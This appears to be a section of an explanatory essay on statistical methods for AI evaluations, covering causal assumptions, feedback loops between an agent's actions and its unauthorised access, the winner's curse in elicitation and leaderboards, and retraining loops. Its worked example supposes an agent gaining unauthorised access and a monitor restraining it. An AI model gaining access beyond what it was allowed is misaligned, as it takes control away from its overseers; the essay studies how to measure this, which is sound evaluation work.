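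These methods need three assumptions. First, the result observed under a plan must be the result that imposing the plan would produce. Second, each decision must be unrelated to how the run would turn out, once the analyst accounts for the recorded history. Third, every decision must have some chance of occurring after every history. An agent's unrecorded leaning towards safety could violate the second assumption, as in the sepsis task. The third fails if an agent always tests after a fault, because the data then include no runs in which it skips the test after a fault.

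Evaluators can satisfy the last two assumptions by also randomising the later decision. For example, software could force or block the second test at random, with different probabilities depending on whether the draft has a fault. Evaluators would still need the g-formula or weights to analyse the results, but they would no longer have to assume that they had recorded everything that influenced the agent's choice.

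Effects are harder to estimate in long runs. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* writes out the g-formula for three treatment times, and each extra time requires another model of how the intermediate variables change. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that errors in these models compound over long sequences, and that weights become highly variable if some decisions are rare after certain histories. If an agent has a 50% chance of testing at each checkpoint, only about one run in a thousand will include tests at all of the first ten. For long runs, evaluators will usually get better answers by randomising one or two policies that each apply to the whole run.

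### When only the end state is visible

An agent that takes more actions may gain more unauthorised access, which may allow it to take more actions. Sometimes evaluators see only totals from the end of a run, so they can't separate this loop into steps over time. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a process has no cycles over time, but a structural causal model of its equilibrium can have them. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its causes and random noise.

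Equations with a cycle may have no solution or more than one. For example, x = y and y = x hold whenever x and y are equal, while x = y + 1 and y = x have no solution. A model is uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for almost every value of the noise. Models without cycles always meet this condition.

Fixing a variable at a set value can make a solvable model unsolvable. Suppose x = y + z + e, y = x and z = −y, where e is noise. Then y and z cancel, and x = e. If evaluators set z to 1, the remaining equations require x = x + 1 + e, which is impossible unless e = −1. The variable z could represent a monitor that restrains an agent more as the agent's access grows. Fixing the monitor's strength removes the model's only limit on the feedback between x and y.

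Bongers and colleagues define a class of "simple" models that avoid these problems. In a simple model, the equations for every subset of the variables have exactly one solution, whatever values the other variables take. Any variable can then be set to any value, and the model will still predict a unique distribution of results. In a linear model, a subset meets this condition if a particular matrix has an inverse. For two variables that affect each other, this means the product of the two effects must not equal 1.

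Even if the equations have a unique solution, the process may not reach it. If the product of the effects were 1.5, each pass around the loop would produce a change 1.5 times as large as the last. The equations would still have a solution, but the real process would move further and further from it until something outside the model stopped it.

### Simultaneous equations

Let M be the number of actions an agent takes, Y the access it gains and E the strength of elicitation, all in standardised units:

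Y = 0.5M + u

M = E + 0.4Y + v

Evaluators assign E at random, and u and v are noise. All three are independent and have a variance of 1. The product of the effects in the loop is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the equations have a single solution:

M = 1.25E + 1.25v + 0.5u

Y = 0.625E + 0.625v + 1.25u

Regressing Y on M gives their covariance divided by the variance of M, which is 2.1875/3.375 ≈ 0.65. This is higher than the true effect of 0.5 because anything in u that increases access also leads to more actions, so M contains part of the noise in Y. More runs would not remove this bias.

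Adding E to the regression, as the usual mediation analysis does, makes the error worse. The coefficient for M becomes 0.78, and E appears to have a direct effect of −0.34 on access, although its true direct effect is zero. An analyst would wrongly conclude that strong elicitation makes an agent safer for a given number of actions.

Using E as an instrument solves the problem, because E affects access only through actions and is unrelated to the noise. Raising E by one unit raises actions (M) by 1.25 and access (Y) by 0.625, so the estimated effect of one action on access is 0.625/1.25 = 0.5. This is the effect when evaluators set the number of actions directly, breaking the loop. If they instead make a change that would add one action if there were no loop, feedback brings the increase to 1.25 actions, and access rises by 0.625.

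Suppose that strong elicitation also gives the agent better tools, which raise access directly by 0.3. Raising E by one unit then raises M by 1.4 and Y by 1.0, so the instrumental-variable estimate is 1.0/1.4 = 0.71 instead of 0.5. Mediation analysis is meant to estimate this direct effect, but E is a valid instrument only if the direct effect is zero. We therefore can't use E alone to estimate both the direct effect of elicitation on access and the effect of actions on access.

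A second randomly assigned variable can separate the two effects if it changes the number of actions but has no direct effect on access. For example, evaluators could vary the agent's action allowance, W. If one unit of W adds one unit to the equation for M, M ends up 1.25 higher and Y 0.625 higher, so the effect of actions on access is again 0.625 / 1.25 = 0.5. The direct effect of elicitation is then 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.3. To measure the effect of access on actions (0.4), evaluators would need another variable that changes access without directly changing the number of actions.

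Even when every coefficient is known, a loop allows more than one way to split the total effect of 1.0. With actions (M) held fixed, the direct effect of elicitation is 0.3, which leaves 0.7 to attribute to actions. But if engineers kept the better tools and removed only elicitation's direct effect on actions, access would still rise by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, because the extra access would lead to further actions. If they did the reverse, access would rise by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The two splits differ by 0.075, which is the part of the tools' effect on access that passes through those further actions.

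### Stopping when the score is high enough

When evaluators keep changing the elicitation until they like the score, the final score partly reflects luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose they try ten methods on 100 independent samples each, and every method has a true success rate of 0.30. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046. The highest of ten such results is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the expected best score is about 0.37.

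The same thing happens if evaluators stop at the first method that reaches a target. A single method here has about an 8% chance of scoring 0.37 or more, but the chance that at least one of ten will is about 57%. A developer choosing between ten safety prompts faces the opposite error. If the true rate of harmful behaviour is 0.30 under every prompt, the best one will appear to reduce it to about 0.23.

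The winner's curse also means that the best score measured so far may not be a lower limit on a model's ceiling, although the real success rate of the best method is. In the example, none of the ten methods has a real success rate above 0.30, but the reported score is typically higher than that.

Elicitation methods usually do differ, so part of the winner's lead will be real. Suppose the methods' true rates vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of ten will then score about 0.40 on average and have a true rate of about 0.36. It is better than the typical method, but its score exaggerates the improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this reasoning on small Qwen models that rewrote their own prompts, using 600 held-out questions for each task to measure the real gains. Across nine settings, which used between 8 and 256 questions to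 choose the prompt, the exaggeration was about as large as expected from the noise.

Luck can also affect which model leads a public ranking. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. To estimate the winner's curse, the amount by which luck inflates the top score, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats. They measured how much higher the winner of each draw scored on that draw than on the full benchmark, then scaled down the average difference because the full benchmark has more tasks. The correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

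Xu and colleagues checked the correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking entries on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it would not detect that a developer had trained on the benchmark or submitted the best of many private variants.

Larger tests reduce the winner's curse. In theory, when several models are equally good, the effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks. In the example with ten methods, using 400 samples per method would lower the expected best score from 0.37 to about 0.335. Testing every method on the same questions also helps, because an easy set of questions then raises all the scores.

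### Remedies for adaptive elicitation

The simplest protection is for evaluators to decide in advance how many elicitation methods they will try, and to use the same number for every model. Otherwise they may keep trying new methods on whichever model scores lower than they expected, so that a model's score affects how much elicitation it gets. Suppose two models have a true rate of 0.30 under every method, and evaluators report each model's best score. If they try one method on the first model and ten on the second, the second will appear about seven points more capable. Using the same number of methods still doesn't remove the bias from each model's own score.

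Evaluators can remove that bias by choosing a method on one set of items, then reporting its score on items they didn't use in the search. In the example, the expected score falls from 0.37 back to 0.30. If the evaluators dislike the new result and resume the search, they need another fresh set.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more efficient protocol. After the search ends, evaluators freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of items in two. They use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, then average the results across splits. In tests of eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, the protocol sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

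In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a candidate that scored 0.37 would get only about 7% more weight than one that scored 0.30, so their estimate is close to the average for the shortlist. That average may be well below what users would get from the shortlist's best member. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may differ from the performance of the prompt that the search returns. Evaluators who plan to use a single prompt can test that prompt on fresh items instead.

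Evaluators should also log every attempt, including the abandoned ones. Readers need to know that 0.37 was the best of ten attempts to estimate how much of it is luck. The log also shows how much effort the result took, which matters in judging whether an attacker could repeat it. For similar reasons, Ulurmak and Kurban call for safety results at attempt budgets that evaluators specify in advance.

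### Loops between model versions

Developers who retrain a model after a bad result can mistake luck for progress. Suppose a model behaves harmfully on 10% of prompts, and its developer retrains it whenever a test of 100 prompts finds at least 14 failures. About 12% of tests will reach that threshold by chance, and those tests will find about 15 failures on average. If the retraining does nothing, the next test on new prompts will find about ten. The developer would appear to have removed a third of the harmful behaviour. Testing the old version on the same new prompts would reveal the mistake.

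The g-formula could in principle handle this loop too, with each version as one step. In practice, a developer releases only a few versions and keeps many training decisions secret. If developers always retrain after a bad safety result, there are also no cases without retraining to compare against.

Evaluators can at least separate changes in the test from changes in the model. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend version-locked tests, which stay the same over time. When researchers introduce a harder test, they can run the old and new models on both versions, but the old questions may have influenced the new model's training. A private set of questions offers some protection if developers don't receive detailed scores on it after every attempt.
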